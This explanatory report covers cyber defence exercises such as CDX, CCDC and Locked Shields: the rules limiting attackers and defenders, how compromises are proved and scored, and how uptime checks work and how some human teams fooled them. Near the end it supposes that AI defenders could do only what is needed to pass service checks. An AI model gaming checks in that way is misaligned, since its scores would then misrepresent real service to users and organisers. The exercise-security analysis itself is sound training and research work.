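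ISEAGE's explanation seems too strong, because real defenders do block hostile addresses, and even a temporary block can give them more time. A better reason for the ban is that blocking could be much more effective on a small simulated internet, where attackers may have few other addresses to use. An advantage of CDX's approach is that students can still decide, as a real administrator would, whether stopping an attacker is worth cutting off some legitimate users.

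### Hours, tools and preparation

CDX students could work on their networks only between 09:00 and 22:00. They could enter the building up to an hour early but could not touch a keyboard. One student had to be on duty as watch officer throughout the day. Each team also had to post on its website its duty roster and any periods when it expected to be short-staffed, which would be useful to an intruder.

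The attack phase in 2017 lasted 55 hours, and the students spent 22 of them locked out of their own systems. Many companies, by contrast, have staff on call at night or pay another firm to watch their networks. NSA did not say why it set the lockout hours, but without them a school with enough students to work in shifts would have had an advantage, and students at the other schools would have gone without sleep.

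The software limits also excluded commercial security products. Nobody could buy or lend a team products from suppliers such as Blue Coat and FireEye, which NSA named as examples. NSA particularly wanted to keep out expensive intrusion prevention systems. Teams could use ordinary commercial software such as Windows if it was properly licensed.

Competitions still restrict the tools defenders can use. CyberForce students can use only free or open-source software and free trials that do not require a credit card. CCDC teams can use online resources only if every other team could use them too. Teams that write their own tools must publish them at least three months beforehand, stop changing them before the event and get the organisers' approval. The organisers can share the links with the other teams. A company would be unwise to publish its defences for attackers to study, but the rule stops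 a well-resourced university from bringing private tools.

CyberForce has added a ban on using AI tools to defend the network or solve the assigned puzzles. The Department of Energy does not explain the ban, but presumably it wants to test the students' own skills. CCDC's national rules have no general ban on AI, but they forbid team-written tools that rely on outside cloud services. That would rule out a team-written tool that queries a commercial AI model in the cloud.

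Defenders get very different amounts of time to learn their network. CyberForce students had 12 days, from getting access by 3 November 2025 to facing the attackers on 15 November. Locked Shields allowed a single day in 2022, though a short deadline suits a scenario about a rapid reaction team. In either case, the defenders lack the experience of an administrator who has looked after the same network for years and knows that the unusual connection every Tuesday night is the payroll system making a backup. A blue team seeing that connection for the first time might waste an hour investigating it, or might dismiss a real intrusion because the whole network looks unusual.

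### Defenders may not strike back

Every set of rules here forbids the blue team from attacking the red team. In CDX, a team could lose up to half its points for a violation, although students could practise attacking in a separate challenge. CyberForce disqualifies a team for offensive action, and so does CCDC if the target is outside the team's own network. Rules published by Illinois State University for a student competition also ban port scans.

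The ban on attacks by defenders stops students from spending the exercise fighting each other or disabling the red team before anyone has learned anything. It probably reduces realism little for a civilian company, because breaking into an attacker's computer would be illegal in many countries anyway, but it matters more for a military unit with orders to hit back. The ban also makes the attackers' job easier because they do not have to protect their own machines from the defenders, whereas real criminals have to worry about the police and rival criminals.

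It can be hard to tell where defence ends and attack begins. CCDC explicitly allows a team to send a TCP reset, a message that ends a network connection, in response to suspicious activity. Students who are unsure whether an action counts as offensive are supposed to ask the organisers first.

### Would a real workplace accept it?

Rules that list forbidden actions will always miss some, so Iowa State also grades whether the defenders behaved sensibly. ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide* assigns 10 per cent of a team's total score to an evaluation by the red team after the attack phase. Of the 250 points available in this evaluation, up to 100 are for "Appropriate Measures", up to 100 for "Rational Responses", and up to 50 for general conduct, physical security and anything else the evaluators consider important.

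The red team scores appropriate measures by considering whether the defences would survive in a real organisation "both technically and politically". A team that made its website safer by breaking the file upload feature would lose marks, because people who needed to upload files would not accept it. The red team scores rational responses by looking at what defenders did during an attack. ISEAGE discourages them from blocking large ranges of addresses, deleting users' web pages or repeatedly disconnecting users, which it calls "whack-a-mole". Doing nothing can count as a rational response.

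The red team knows best how a blue team reacted to each attack, which is a reason to let it do the grading. But the blue team was also trying to frustrate the red team. If a blue team kept throwing the red team off its machines, it might get low marks because its methods were unreasonable, or because they worked and annoyed the graders. ISEAGE could reduce this problem by having the simulated users grade the same responses, since they would have to live with the effects.

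### How organisers enforce the limits

The white cell can deduct points from blue teams for small violations. Attackers have no points to lose, so the white cell mostly has to rely on instructions, supervision and the threat of removal to control them.

The signed statement in CDX made it harder for an attacker to claim ignorance. The white cell also monitored the red team and the simulated users, and the blue teams had to sign agreements allowing their network traffic to be monitored. A signature would mean little for an AI agent, so whoever runs one needs to be able to watch and stop it.

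Organizers of student competitions supervise people as well as networks. At the Northeast regional of CCDC, moderators in the competition rooms report violations to senior referees, according to the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League. NCCDC warns competitors that it may log everything on the competition network and release the logs. In CyberForce, the white team keeps administrative accounts in the students' cloud environment but can use them only for scoring and enforcing the rules.

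CyberForce deducts only 10 points out of a possible 10,000 if a student sends a private message to the staff instead of opening a ticket, and 150 for each machine with the wrong name. Interfering with the scoreboard means disqualification. In CCDC, someone who behaves unprofessionally may first get a warning, but the organisers can go straight to a penalty, disqualification or expulsion for serious misconduct. Expelled competitors cannot return for at least 12 months.

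CCDC and Iowa State can also remove red team members who misbehave. In the Department of Energy's guard exercises, anyone who deliberately breaks the rules must leave, and their managers are told. Removal is a severe punishment for someone who has given up a week to take part, and it weakens the red team for the rest of the exercise, so a referee may be reluctant to use it for anything less than tampering.

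### The Pentagon's experience with restricted red teams

Military commanders have another reason to limit attackers, because their exercises often use the same networks as their real operations. In fiscal year 2003, Congress told DOT&E to assess those networks every year, and DOT&E's reports describe what happens when a red team has to limit its attacks.

In 2014, exercise leaders usually let red teams enter a network and copy information from it but not shut it down. They also usually prevented the opposing force from using stolen information, such as a battle plan, to avoid disrupting the rest of the exercise. DOT&E considered these limits understandable but warned that they could create "a false sense of security". Several exercises that year did allow some denial of service or alteration of data.

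The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already tried to change this in 2011, when he ordered the major commands to test their critical missions against realistic cyber attacks within three years. The commands let red teams into their exercises but kept the attacks small because they did not consider cyber defence part of the training. By 2016 DOT&E had seen restrictions ease, but it reported that those in charge still "seldom allow fully representative cyber-attacks". It accepted that caution was appropriate when an attack might endanger people. In another report, DOT&E said the realistic demonstrations the chairman had ordered were still not routine.

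DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) found a growing gap between the abilities of the Pentagon's red teams and those of hostile states. Even with every restriction lifted, a red team could not fight like a foreign intelligence service without the same skills and tools.

Several commands had made their exercises more realistic by fiscal year 2023, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, but DOT&E still wanted a wider range of disruption. It had designed a wargame partly to let leaders experience the kind of degraded network that training exercises generally did not permit. DOT&E has also proposed that every major exercise include a "fight-through objective" to give units practice at continuing their mission during an attack. Recent tests of military equipment had similar limits, including safety restrictions and systems that testers could not attack, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025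 Annual Report* (2026).

The restrictions mostly hid what would happen after a break-in, not whether attackers could get in. Even in 2014, red teams imitating attackers of beginner or intermediate skill showed that many military missions were at risk, but commanders seldom saw one of those missions fail. The public reports do not give the number of attacks the rules prevented, so readers cannot tell from them how much more damage the red teams could have done.

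DOT&E suggested in 2016 that closed networks might be the only acceptable place for red teams to do everything an advanced state could do. CDX and Locked Shields both use closed networks, yet CDX banned flooding attacks and Locked Shields saves most disruption until the end. Since these limits aren't needed to protect real military operations, the organisers probably chose them to keep the exercise fair and to leave the defenders with working systems on the second day.

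Short exercises also limit attackers, regardless of the rules. DOT&E found that red teams with long-term access to military networks uncovered serious weaknesses that more than ten years of one- to two-week exercises had missed. The attack phases of CDX and Locked Shields were even shorter, lasting no more than three days. An intruder who would normally spend a month quietly studying a company has to skip most of that work.

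The table lists the main limits. Where organisers did not state a purpose, it gives the most likely one.

| Rule | Purpose | Behaviour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Try each attack on every school (CDX) | Fair ranking | Concentrating on the easiest victim |
| Leave scoring systems and the user relay alone (CDX) | Reliable scores and working simulated users | Getting in through trusted monitoring or support systems |
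| No flooding (CDX) | Protecting shared connections | Causing outages without breaking in |
| No denial of service from 20:00 to 09:00 (CDX) | Sparing students damage they cannot repair | Striking when nobody is there |
| Stop on the white cell's order (CDX, Iowa State) | Time to fix faults and settle disputes | Taking advantage of confusion |
| Attack availability last (Locked Shields) | Keeping systems running for training | Early sabotage |
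| Users open files on request (Locked Shields) | Practice against an intruder already inside | Phishing that fails or that someone reports |
| Macros and scripts stay on (CDX) | Normal office work | Turning off risky features |
| Ask before handling incidents on workstations (CDX) | Protecting simulated users' work | Isolating an infected machine at once |
| No manual address blocks (Iowa State, CyberForce) | Preventing a trick that may work only in a game | Blocking known hostile addresses |
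| No access from 22:00 to 09:00 (CDX) | Equal working hours | Night shifts and on-call staff |
| No bought-in security products (CDX, CyberForce) | Equal budgets | Using commercial defences |
| One day to learn the network (Locked Shields, 2022) | Rapid reaction scenario | Relying on years of familiarity |
| No striking back (all) | Keeping the exercise defensive | Counterattacks on the intruder's machines |

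## Proving and scoring a compromise

An attack can stay within the rules and still fail, so the white cell needs proof of a compromise before it takes points from the defenders. It cannot rely on either side's word, because the attackers may overstate what they did and the defenders may not have noticed the attack.

Organisers accept three main kinds of proof. The red team can submit the contents of a token for software to check, show a referee a screenshot or recording, or write a report for people to grade. All three miss some real intrusions and can credit an attacker with something that did not happen.

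### Tokens checked by software

In CDX, each token file that Token Agent planted held random numbers and a cryptographic signature, so nobody could forge one. An attacker who found a token copied its contents and submitted them to the scoring system, which compared them with the tokens then in use. Token Agent replaced the files regularly, so old copies were no longer valid. It also monitored the files and reported any change, so an attacker who altered a token had nothing to submit.

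NSA used the same files to judge how much control an attacker had. Any account on a machine could read them, so a copied token showed at least an ordinary user's access. An altered token indicated full administrative control. Iowa State University can make this distinction by where it places the files. Its *ICDC 2025 Scenario* (2025) puts one flag on a file server in /root/, a folder that normally only the administrator can open, and another in /etc/, where ordinary users can usually read files.

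A token proves access only if the attacker finds it. NSA (2017) described students on the red team who first tried to get into the defenders' networks and then looked for tokens to submit. If one of them had spent an hour reading messages on the mail server without finding the token, the defenders would have lost no confidentiality points.

Stolen passwords are a bigger gap in the scoring. At the 2015 CDX, the attackers got the administrator password for the Windows machines at the US Military Academy, West Point. Petullo, Moses and colleagues (2016), in *The Use of Cyber-Defense Exercises in Undergraduate Computing Education*, called the loss catastrophic. Such a password can give access to much of a network at once, but under the 2017 formula the defenders lost points only for each machine where the attackers used it to read or alter tokens.

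West Point's students also found a way to stop attackers from proving access they already had. For the 2016 exercise they wrote SimpleFlow, software that tracked any program that had read a token and marked whatever that program sent over the network. A filter blocked the marked traffic and imitated the normal reply, so the theft seemed to be working. Petullo and colleagues conceded that attackers could still get tokens out in other ways, but considered those ways slow and error-prone.

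This is a legitimate defence, since a company could protect its payroll files the same way. But the attackers were still on the machine and could have watched the user's work or reached other computers from there. Neither would have lowered the confidentiality score unless they got a token out.

Token scoring can also penalise students for intrusions that never happened. If a student deleted a token folder while tidying up a server, NSA deducted as much as it would have if an attacker had altered the token. Even a real theft may be partly the organisers' doing. The workstation images that NSA supplied in 2016 often contained hidden malware, and the rules barred students from installing certain security updates. The students cleaned the images as well as they could before connecting them, but the red team could get in through any infection they missed, and a token stolen that way would look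 the same as any other.

Software can check some attacks without tokens. In *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, a master's thesis on the 2024 Locked Shields exercise, Tammsoo (2026) explains that Locked Shields uses event logs, which are records of a computer's activity, to decide whether an automated attack succeeded. This works well when the organisers know what a successful attack will leave in the log, but a human attacker who improvises may leave different traces or none.

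### Screenshots and recordings

A recording can show almost anything an attacker does on a screen, including actions for which nobody planted a token. *Cyber-Physical War Gaming* (Colbert, Sullivan and Kott, 2017) sets out a sample scoring scheme for a US Army Research Laboratory war game about a smartphone factory. Unlike CDX, the scheme gives the attackers points of their own. They earn 10 points for opening a remote session on one of the company's computers, if they show the white cell a video of the session with the computer's address visible. They earn another 10 for running a command that requires administrative rights, if they show a screen capture of it.

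Screenshots and screen recordings are easy to fake. An attacker could give a spare computer the target's name and address, or edit the address in the image. Even a genuine recording covers only the minutes the attacker chose to record. A referee who sees an administrator's session may also not know whether the attacker broke in or found the session already open.

Under the laboratory's plan, referees can check a video against the network traffic, system logs and screen recordings that the white cell keeps. Players on both sides also write notes to help validate the points. If the traffic shows no connection to the company's computer at the time of the video, the referee has good reason to reject the video. For some achievements, the attackers do not have to supply evidence. When they report that they have stopped a service, for example, the white cell tries to use it and awards the points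 if the service stays down for 10 minutes.

### Findings graded by people

CCDC red teams write reports on their own successes. qweary wrote that one group of attackers at the 2026 final had more than 2,500 points in "accepted red team reports", which implies that a report could also be rejected.

A written finding can describe things that no token captures, such as several small mistakes that together exposed a customer database, and explain why they matter. However, skilled attackers who write poor reports will look less successful than they were. A confident description may persuade a grader who has no time to inspect the machine, and two attackers may report the same break-in separately. Tammsoo cites earlier research finding that many reviews after exercises rest on subjective interpretation and make too little use of digital records. Graders can reduce this problem by asking for logs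 with every report.

Teams also dispute different things depending on the form of proof. With a token, a blue team might argue that its own student changed it, although NSA had ruled in advance that this made no difference. Disputes over a video are more likely to be about whether it is genuine, and disputes over a written finding are more likely to be about how many points it deserves.

### The CDX formula

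For the 2017 exercise, NSA divided each day into four six-hour periods and gave every blue team a percentage score for confidentiality and integrity in each one. The calculation treats servers and user workstations as separate groups, and both start the period at 100 per cent. A group loses 25 percentage points for each machine on which the attackers read a token and 50 for each machine on which they alter one. It cannot fall below zero. NSA then combined the two groups:

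Period score = 0.70 × server score + 0.30 × workstation score

The same kind of breach on the same machine counts only once per period, because NSA wanted to prevent the red team from driving a score down by repeating it. Reading a token and altering one are different breaches, so if an attacker does both on one machine, the machine's group loses 75 points.

One of NSA's examples covers 10:00 to 16:00. The attackers read tokens on three servers, one of them twice. They also read the token on a workstation three times and altered it once. Only five of these eight events count.

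| Group | Breaches that count | Deduction | Group score | Share of period score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 3 read | 3 × 25 = 75 | 25% | 0.70 × 25 = 17.5 |
| Workstations | 1 read, 1 altered | 25 + 50 = 75 | 25% | 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 |
| **Period score** | | | | **25%** |

NSA describes the server breaches as integrity breaches in its last line, but this must be a slip, because three altered tokens would have reduced the server score to zero.

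With these weights, the defenders lose 17.5 points of the period score for the first token that attackers read on a server and 7.5 for the first on a workstation. The formula weights all machines in a group equally, so the server that looks up network names counts as much as the mail server, which holds far more that an intruder might want to read.

### Four servers or ten

Suppose that attacker A reads the tokens on four servers, while attacker B takes full control of ten servers and alters the token on each. Neither touches a workstation. A's deduction is 4 × 25, or 100 points. B's would be 10 × 50, or 500 points, but deductions stop at 100. Both leave the defenders with nothing for their servers and full marks for their workstations:

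0.70 × 0 + 0.30 × 100 = 30 per cent

Nobody could tell from the defenders' score which attacker they had faced, because an attacker who altered tokens on only two servers would also have left it at 30 per cent.

The example needs an unusually spread-out network. NSA listed token folders for only four types of server: mail, web, file transfer and the domain name service, which looks up network names. B's victim would therefore have to divide these over ten machines. The rules allowed this and required a token on each machine that a service needed. *CDX*, a page where Petullo, Klimkowski and colleagues present data from the exercise, lists 28 virtual machines in West Point's whole network in 2017, including workstations.

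NSA's own security advice included separating functions across machines, so that an intruder who breaks into one must still break into the others. Under this formula, though, a team that split a service over three machines gave the attackers three tokens to find, and it lost as many points for each theft as if the whole service had been on one machine.

NSA did not explain the ceiling, but it probably limited how much one bad morning could hurt a team's score for the week. Once the server score reached zero, students could lose another eight servers in the same period without losing any more confidentiality or integrity points. They could still earn availability points from a machine that the attackers controlled. Petullo and colleagues describe at least one occasion in 2016 when students left a compromised machine running for that reason.

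The formula can give A and B different scores if one of them stays longer. NSA averaged the scores from nine periods between 10:00 on 11 April and 16:00 on 13 April. If the students shut A out after one period, their average would be (30 + 8 × 100) / 9, or about 92 per cent. If B kept control of the ten servers and altered tokens in every period, the average would be 30. But A could also have brought the average to 30 by staying on four servers and reading a fresh token each time.

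The boundaries between periods are arbitrary too. An attacker who reads a server's token at 10:05 and 15:55 causes one deduction, but one who reads it at 15:55 and 16:05 causes two because a new period has started.

The 2016 results show that scores can make serious intrusions look mild. Petullo and colleagues report that the red team took tokens from every functioning academy network "with ease", yet the average confidentiality and integrity score was 81.63 per cent. If NSA used the same formula that year, a team would get roughly this score when attackers read one server's token in each period and did nothing else. West Point won the exercise with a below-average 77 per cent in this category, but it had the best availability score. The highest confidentiality and integrity score was 100 per cent, which presumably went to a team whose network was not functioning, since every functioning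 network had lost tokens.

An organiser who wants to compare attackers could publish the full tally beside the capped score. Readers would then see that A read four tokens and B altered ten.

### Why the score came late

NSA held these scores back until the end of each period so that a sudden drop would not reveal an intrusion. A company has no scoreboard, so it has to learn about an intrusion from its own monitoring, from an outsider or from the damage.

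The delay did not remove the warning completely, because the students had the formula. If the attackers had only read one server's token, the score would be 82.5 per cent, a figure no other combination of breaches gives. A team that saw that score after 16:00 could work out that someone had been on one of its servers, though not which one, and could ignore the workstations.

Releasing these scores during play makes stealth harder to measure, because they can alert defenders to an intruder. If scores are first released at 16:00, an intruder still hidden then has evaded the defenders' own monitoring. If the students find the same intruder at 17:00, the scoreboard may have led them to it. Anyone testing an attacker's ability to hide should withhold these scores until play ends, or count only the time before the first release.

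NCCDC gives teams no running totals during play, although they may learn their rankings at the start of each day. In the Army laboratory's scheme, teams know their own score but not their opponents'. Points for a break-in are added to the attackers' score, so a quiet break-in does not change the score the defenders see.

### Winning points back with a report

In CCDC, a blue team that discovers a successful attack can write an incident report, which may reduce the penalty if it is thorough and correctly identifies and deals with the attack. An incomplete or vague report earns nothing. NCCDC expects the report to describe what happened, including the network addresses involved, a timeline, any passwords the attackers cracked, the access they gained and the damage they did. The team also has to discuss what the attack affected and give a plan for fixing it.

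NECCDL, which runs the Northeast regional, may increase the penalty if a report is very poor. It also caps the total red team deduction at half of the available points, so a team may lose no more points to a second intruder than it has already lost to the first.

NECCDL tells students to write the executive summary of an incident report in terms their grandparents would understand, to explain the effect on the business accurately and to include screenshots. It also warns them against reporting "bogus incidents". Reporting the organisers' own service checker as an attacker is a particularly bad example.

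CCDC's national rules do not specify how much a good report is worth, but ISEAGE gives figures for Iowa State's competitions. A blue team there loses 100 points whenever the red team captures a flag or plants one of its own on a server. The blue team can earn back up to 50 by explaining how the attack happened and how it will prevent a repeat. The red team decides how many points the explanation deserves.

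Two teams might each lose five flags to the same attacker. If one explains all five perfectly, it ends up 250 points down, while the other loses 500 if it explains none. The attacker appears twice as successful against the second team, although it did the same thing to both.

Letting students recover points by reporting an intrusion accurately is sensible for training, because they must first detect and investigate it. The points recovered also depend on how well the attacker hides, since a well-hidden intruder leaves the defenders less to report. Red teamers work at hiding their activity. The first rule qweary learned from a mentor was to erase the command history on any machine they entered.

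The final deduction for a compromise depends on how well the defenders write it up as well as how well the attacker hid it. A talented investigator who reconstructs a well-hidden intrusion may recover more points than an exhausted student who describes an obvious one vaguely. Organisers can distinguish the two effects by recording the original penalty and the recovered points separately.

### What the proofs leave out

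The CDX formula does not measure speed within a period. A token that the attackers read at 10:05 lowers the defenders' score as much as one they read at 15:55. NSA did record the times, and Petullo and colleagues have published its list of when Token Agent detected a change on West Point's network or the red team reported a token. Many of the 2016 entries are duplicates, but a researcher could still use the list to work out how long the attackers took to produce their first proof.

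A token's submission time can be hours later than the time of first access. The attackers might break in at 09:20, find a token at 11:00 and submit it after lunch. The red team had to record the time of access in its notes on each token. If the attackers kept those notes carefully, that time is closer to the break-in.

To measure how long an intruder went unnoticed, an organiser needs to learn from the attackers when they got in and from the defenders when they first saw something wrong. CCDC's incident reports could supply some of the defenders' times, but only for intrusions the students found. Leaving out the intrusions they missed would make the attackers seem easier to catch than they were.

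Failed attempts matter most for calculating a success rate, but they are the hardest to work out from a score. A score of ten tokens could come from attempts to break into 12 machines or 1,000. Even with full logs, someone has to decide what counts as an attempt, since a single scan can touch every machine on a network. The attackers may not know why they failed, because a service behind a good firewall looks much the same from outside as one the defenders have switched off.

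The Army laboratory's scheme counts some of these failures. Defenders earn 10 points for stopping an intruder if they can show the white cell that the intruder was there and use their logs to show that it can no longer connect. An AI attacker could make a fuller count easier, because software can record every command it runs. At the 2026 CCDC final, qweary's AI tool kept a log of both days' operations. A referee would still have to check such a log against the network traffic, as with a screenshot.

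None of the CDX deductions depended on whether the access would have been useful. Red teams that test real organisations often start with a specific goal. CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, described an assessment in which the team set out to reach certain sensitive business systems. It first got into two workstations through deceptive emails. In CDX, the defenders would already have lost 15 points of a period score if the red team had read the tokens on two workstations. CISA's team still had to get from those workstations to the business systems.

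On the way, the team took over a domain controller, the server that manages who can log in across a Windows network. CDX teams also had to run a server for login details, but it was not on NSA's list of token folders, so the attackers would have found a token there only if the students ran a listed service on the same machine.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, about another red team assessment, describes which business systems the attackers reached and reports that the organisation eventually detected much of their activity on its Linux machines. A manager can use both facts to decide what to fix, but a count of tokens would show neither.

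In Colbert and colleagues' factory game, a rival company has hired the attackers to stop smartphone production, and they win outright if the white cell sees the production line stop. Attackers who take over every office computer but never stop the line can still collect points, but they have not met the rival's goal.

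## Measuring whether services stay up

A blue team can score badly if its staff cannot read their email, even if it never loses a token. Organisers measure availability with software that tries to use each required service, often about once a minute, and records whether it worked. A failed check shows that something was wrong, but not who or what caused it. Defenders have also found ways to pass the checks while shutting out real users.

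### A single check

To check a website, the scoring server connects to it, downloads a page and looks for text that should be there. If it finds the text, it records a pass and the time. If it cannot connect or the text is missing, it records a failure. The website's uptime is the share of these checks that passed.

Some checks have to log in to the machine they test. Scoring Engine's *Create New Service Check*, a guide to an open-source scoring program, describes a remote login check in which a script receives the machine's address, a username, a password and a list of commands. The script runs the commands and prints the output. The program passes the check if the output matches what the organisers expected. Referees and defenders can both read the output, which helps them work out why a check failed.

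In the smartphone factory game, Colbert and colleagues have referees connect to each critical service by hand to check whether it is running. The defenders earn five points an hour for each running service. Checking by hand is practical for a handful of services but not for thousands.

The value of a service check depends on the task it performs. A script that only tests whether a mail server responds will pass a server that loses every message. A better script would send a message and then log in to the recipient's mailbox to see whether it arrived.

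### Why defenders do not report their own uptime

Many companies use passive checks, in which each server tests itself and sends the result to a central monitor. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) explains that Locked Shields avoids passive checks because a blue team could block the genuine reports and send forged ones. Locked Shields instead uses active checks, which the scoring server starts, so the defenders don't control when a check runs or what it tests.

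Services also have to work for people inside the defended network, so organisers need to check them from there too. In 2018, Locked Shields did this by connecting a scoring server directly to the teams' internal networks, which took 132 virtual network connections on one machine.

In CDX, copies of the checking software, RubberNeck, ran on the students' own workstations, at headquarters and on the simulated internet. To discourage tampering, NSA encrypted the reports and deducted an hour of a workstation's availability points for any unauthorised change to the software. Each copy checked every school, so a network fault at one school could make other schools' services look unavailable to the copies running there.

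### Thirty-four million checks

In 2018, each of the 22 blue teams in Locked Shields had to protect 140 machines. The organisers monitored 1,425 services on each team's machines, counting some twice because the scoring server reached them over both IPv4 and IPv6. Over 16 hours of play, the organisers ran 34,025,305 checks from five virtual machines.

This works out to about 1,085 checks per service, or one every 53 seconds. Each failed check lowered a service's uptime by about 0.09 percentage points. A service that crashed and restarted within half a minute might have lost no uptime. The first 30 minutes did not count, so teams could install security updates without losing points for the interruption.

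Less frequent checks measure uptime less precisely. ISEAGE scans services every five minutes in Iowa State's competitions, so a four-minute outage may go unnoticed, while a ten-second outage during a scan counts the same as five minutes of downtime.

### Turning uptime into points

Until 2021, Locked Shields punished even short outages heavily. Each service had a weight, W, which was the most points it could earn. If U is its uptime, from 0 to 1, then:

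Points = W × W^(U−1)

A service with a weight of 1,000 earned all 1,000 points if it never failed a check, but only about half at 90 per cent uptime. The table compares this curve with a straight line and with an S-shaped curve like the one that later replaced it.

| Uptime | Time down in 16 hours | Locked Shields before 2021 | Example S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
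| 99% | 10 minutes | 933 | 996 | 990 |
| 95% | 48 minutes | 708 | 970 | 950 |
| 90% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 501 | 897 | 900 |
| 80% | 3 hours 12 minutes | 251 | 509 | 800 |
| 50% | 8 hours | 32 | 3 | 500 |

Pihelgas justified the old curve by pointing out that companies commonly expect their systems to work 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows about ten minutes of downtime a week, or less than a minute in a 16-hour exercise. That is a standard for ordinary business and seems harsh for two days of constant attacks.

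The old curve also gave teams little reason to repair a service that had already been down for hours. A team lost 499 points for the first 96 minutes of downtime, but only 16 for another 96 minutes if the service was already at 50 per cent. Teams lost more points when the same total downtime was spread across many services. If ten services of this weight each failed for 9.6 minutes, the team lost about 670 points, compared with 499 if one service failed for 96 minutes.

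The penalty was steeper for services with higher weights. At 90 per cent uptime, a service worth 1,000 points kept half of them, but one worth 10 points kept 79 per cent. A steeper penalty makes sense for important services, but this one also depended on the scale the organisers chose for the weights. If they had divided every weight by ten, the same outage would have removed a smaller share of the points.

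### The S-shaped curve

In 2021 the organisers switched to a Richards curve, a flexible S-curve. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* gives their reasoning. Users may not mind a short interruption, but after a while their frustration grows quickly. Once a service hardly ever works, they no longer care whether it is up 5 or 10 per cent of the time, because they cannot rely on it either way.

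The example in the table uses the simplest version, an ordinary logistic curve:

Share of points = 1 / (1 + e^(−20 × (U − 0.8)))

The curve is steepest at 80 per cent uptime, and the 20 controls how sharply it falls. The table scales the results so that perfect uptime earns full points. These settings are illustrative and are not the ones Locked Shields used. A full Richards curve can also make one bend of the S sharper than the other.

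The organisers acknowledge that the S shape is a hypothesis and that more research is needed on whether it matches how real users feel. Locked Shields already collects some data that would help. Tammsoo describes a 2024 survey in which the simulated users rated their blue team from 0 to 5 on four questions, including whether it resolved problems effectively and whether it was friendly. Researchers could compare these ratings with uptime, although a friendly team might be rated well even during a severe outage.

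Until someone tests the curve, the points lost to an outage partly reflect the organisers' guess about users' patience. In the table, a service down for 96 minutes loses 499 points under the old curve and 103 under the example S-curve. Minutes of downtime are therefore a better measure than points for comparing attackers from different years.

### The CDX ratio

CDX had a simpler formula:

Availability score = points collected / points available

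Each successful check from a workstation or the simulated internet earned one point, and each one from headquarters earned two. A failed check earned nothing. This scoring gave every required service equal weight, unlike the scoring in Locked Shields. At the Northeast regional of CCDC, NECCDL also awards points only for passed checks, but important services earn more.

NSA then averaged the hourly scores separately for day and night:

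Overall score = 0.80 × daytime average + 0.20 × night-time average

Daytime ran from 10:00 to 22:00 and night from 22:00 to 10:00. Because both lasted 12 hours, an hour of downtime during the day counted four times as much as one at night. Students could return to their keyboards at 09:00, so they had an hour to repair overnight damage before the higher daytime rate applied.

If all of a school's services worked during the day and failed every night, the school would score 80 per cent despite its services being offline half the time. Under the old Locked Shields curve, a service with a weight of 1,000 and 50 per cent uptime would keep only 3 per cent of its points, although Locked Shields did not score overnight.

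The CDX ratio is easier to use for measuring an attacker's effect. Within the same part of the day, two hours of downtime lower it twice as much as one, whether or not the service had been reliable before. However, the same percentage can result from a total outage of one service or partial outages of several, so the organiser would also need to publish the individual checks.

### How defenders fool the checks

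The simplest trick is for defenders to identify the scoring server and block everyone else. The server then records the website as working, even though neither customers nor attackers can reach it. In a normal monitoring system the server would be easy to identify, because its checks come from one address at fixed intervals and the software's name appears in the website's log.

For Locked Shields, Pihelgas made the scoring server switch its public addresses every 5 to 10 minutes. The addresses came from the networks that the red team used, so a team that blocked those networks would also block the checks. Pihelgas also varied the time between checks from 40 to 55 seconds and disguised web checks as visits from an ordinary Firefox browser.

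This made the server harder to spot but did not hide it completely. The interval between requests could change only when the monitoring software restarted, which happened with each change of address. Between restarts, a blue team could see between 5 and 15 evenly spaced requests from the same address. Pihelgas accepted that defenders might still guess which requests came from the scoring server by looking at their content.

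The CDX rulebook gave every school the username and password that RubberNeck used, so its logins were easy to recognise. Hiding the checks mattered less in CDX because many of them came from workstations that the simulated users also needed, and a school that blocked those workstations would have blocked its own users.

Other defenders replace the service itself. Some Locked Shields teams have installed programs that answer any request on the expected port but do nothing useful. A scoring server can detect these programs by requesting something that only the real service could provide.

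Teams have also replaced an entire website with a copy made of fixed pages. The copy looks normal and gives attackers no database to break into, but customers cannot log in or buy anything. Pihelgas countered this with a script that controls a web browser and behaves like a customer in an online shop. It logs in, looks at a few items, puts some in the basket and pays, then checks that the purchase appears under previous orders. Fixed pages would fail at the first step that had to change something.

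Such scripts are complicated, however. If one breaks, it can mark a working website as broken, and the organisers may have trouble finding the fault. A simple check makes fewer such mistakes but is easier to fool.

### Why people still test the services

Human testers can notice problems that nobody thought to write a script for. In Locked Shields, a team loses more points the longer a simulated user's ticket stays open. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* reports that human testing has worked well alongside the automatic checks, partly because people can test complicated systems where a reliable script would be impractical.

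ISEAGE allots 20 per cent of the total score to automatic scans and 20 per cent to usability, which human testers check. The testers complete only two to four full rounds during a competition, but they can catch faults that an automatic scan might miss, such as users' files lost when a team restores an old copy of a server, or a file that someone can upload but cannot open afterwards.

A team could still behave well only while people are testing, so testers should make their visits hard to predict. The white cell can also deter teams from running fake services by imposing special penalties.

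AI defenders that know about service checks could do only what is needed to pass them, as some human teams have done. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, agents in attack-and-defence contests earn 13 points for each round in which a service stays up and lose points when one fails. The instructions to competing agents in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) included the warning "Beware there are active SLA checks", where SLA means the level of service a provider has promised. Organisers should therefore also test AI defenders' services in ways the agents do not expect.

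### What brought the service down?

Pihelgas published a few lines from the Locked Shields scoring log. One shows a failed check on a workstation belonging to team 15, with the message "No route to host". The entry could look the same whether an attacker cut the machine off, a defender disconnected it to stop an intruder, someone misconfigured the firewall, or the organisers' own network failed.

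The Locked Shields organisers think overprotective defenders cause most of the lost uptime. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the timing of the attacks rather than from a count of what caused each outage. Ordinary mistakes, or attackers who crashed a service by accident, could also explain some of the outages.

*Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* describes three teams with similar total scores. Two had high uptime but suffered more from attacks. The third was much better at stopping attacks but had lower uptime, which the organisers thought most likely resulted from its own defensive measures. Three teams are too few to show how common this trade-off is.

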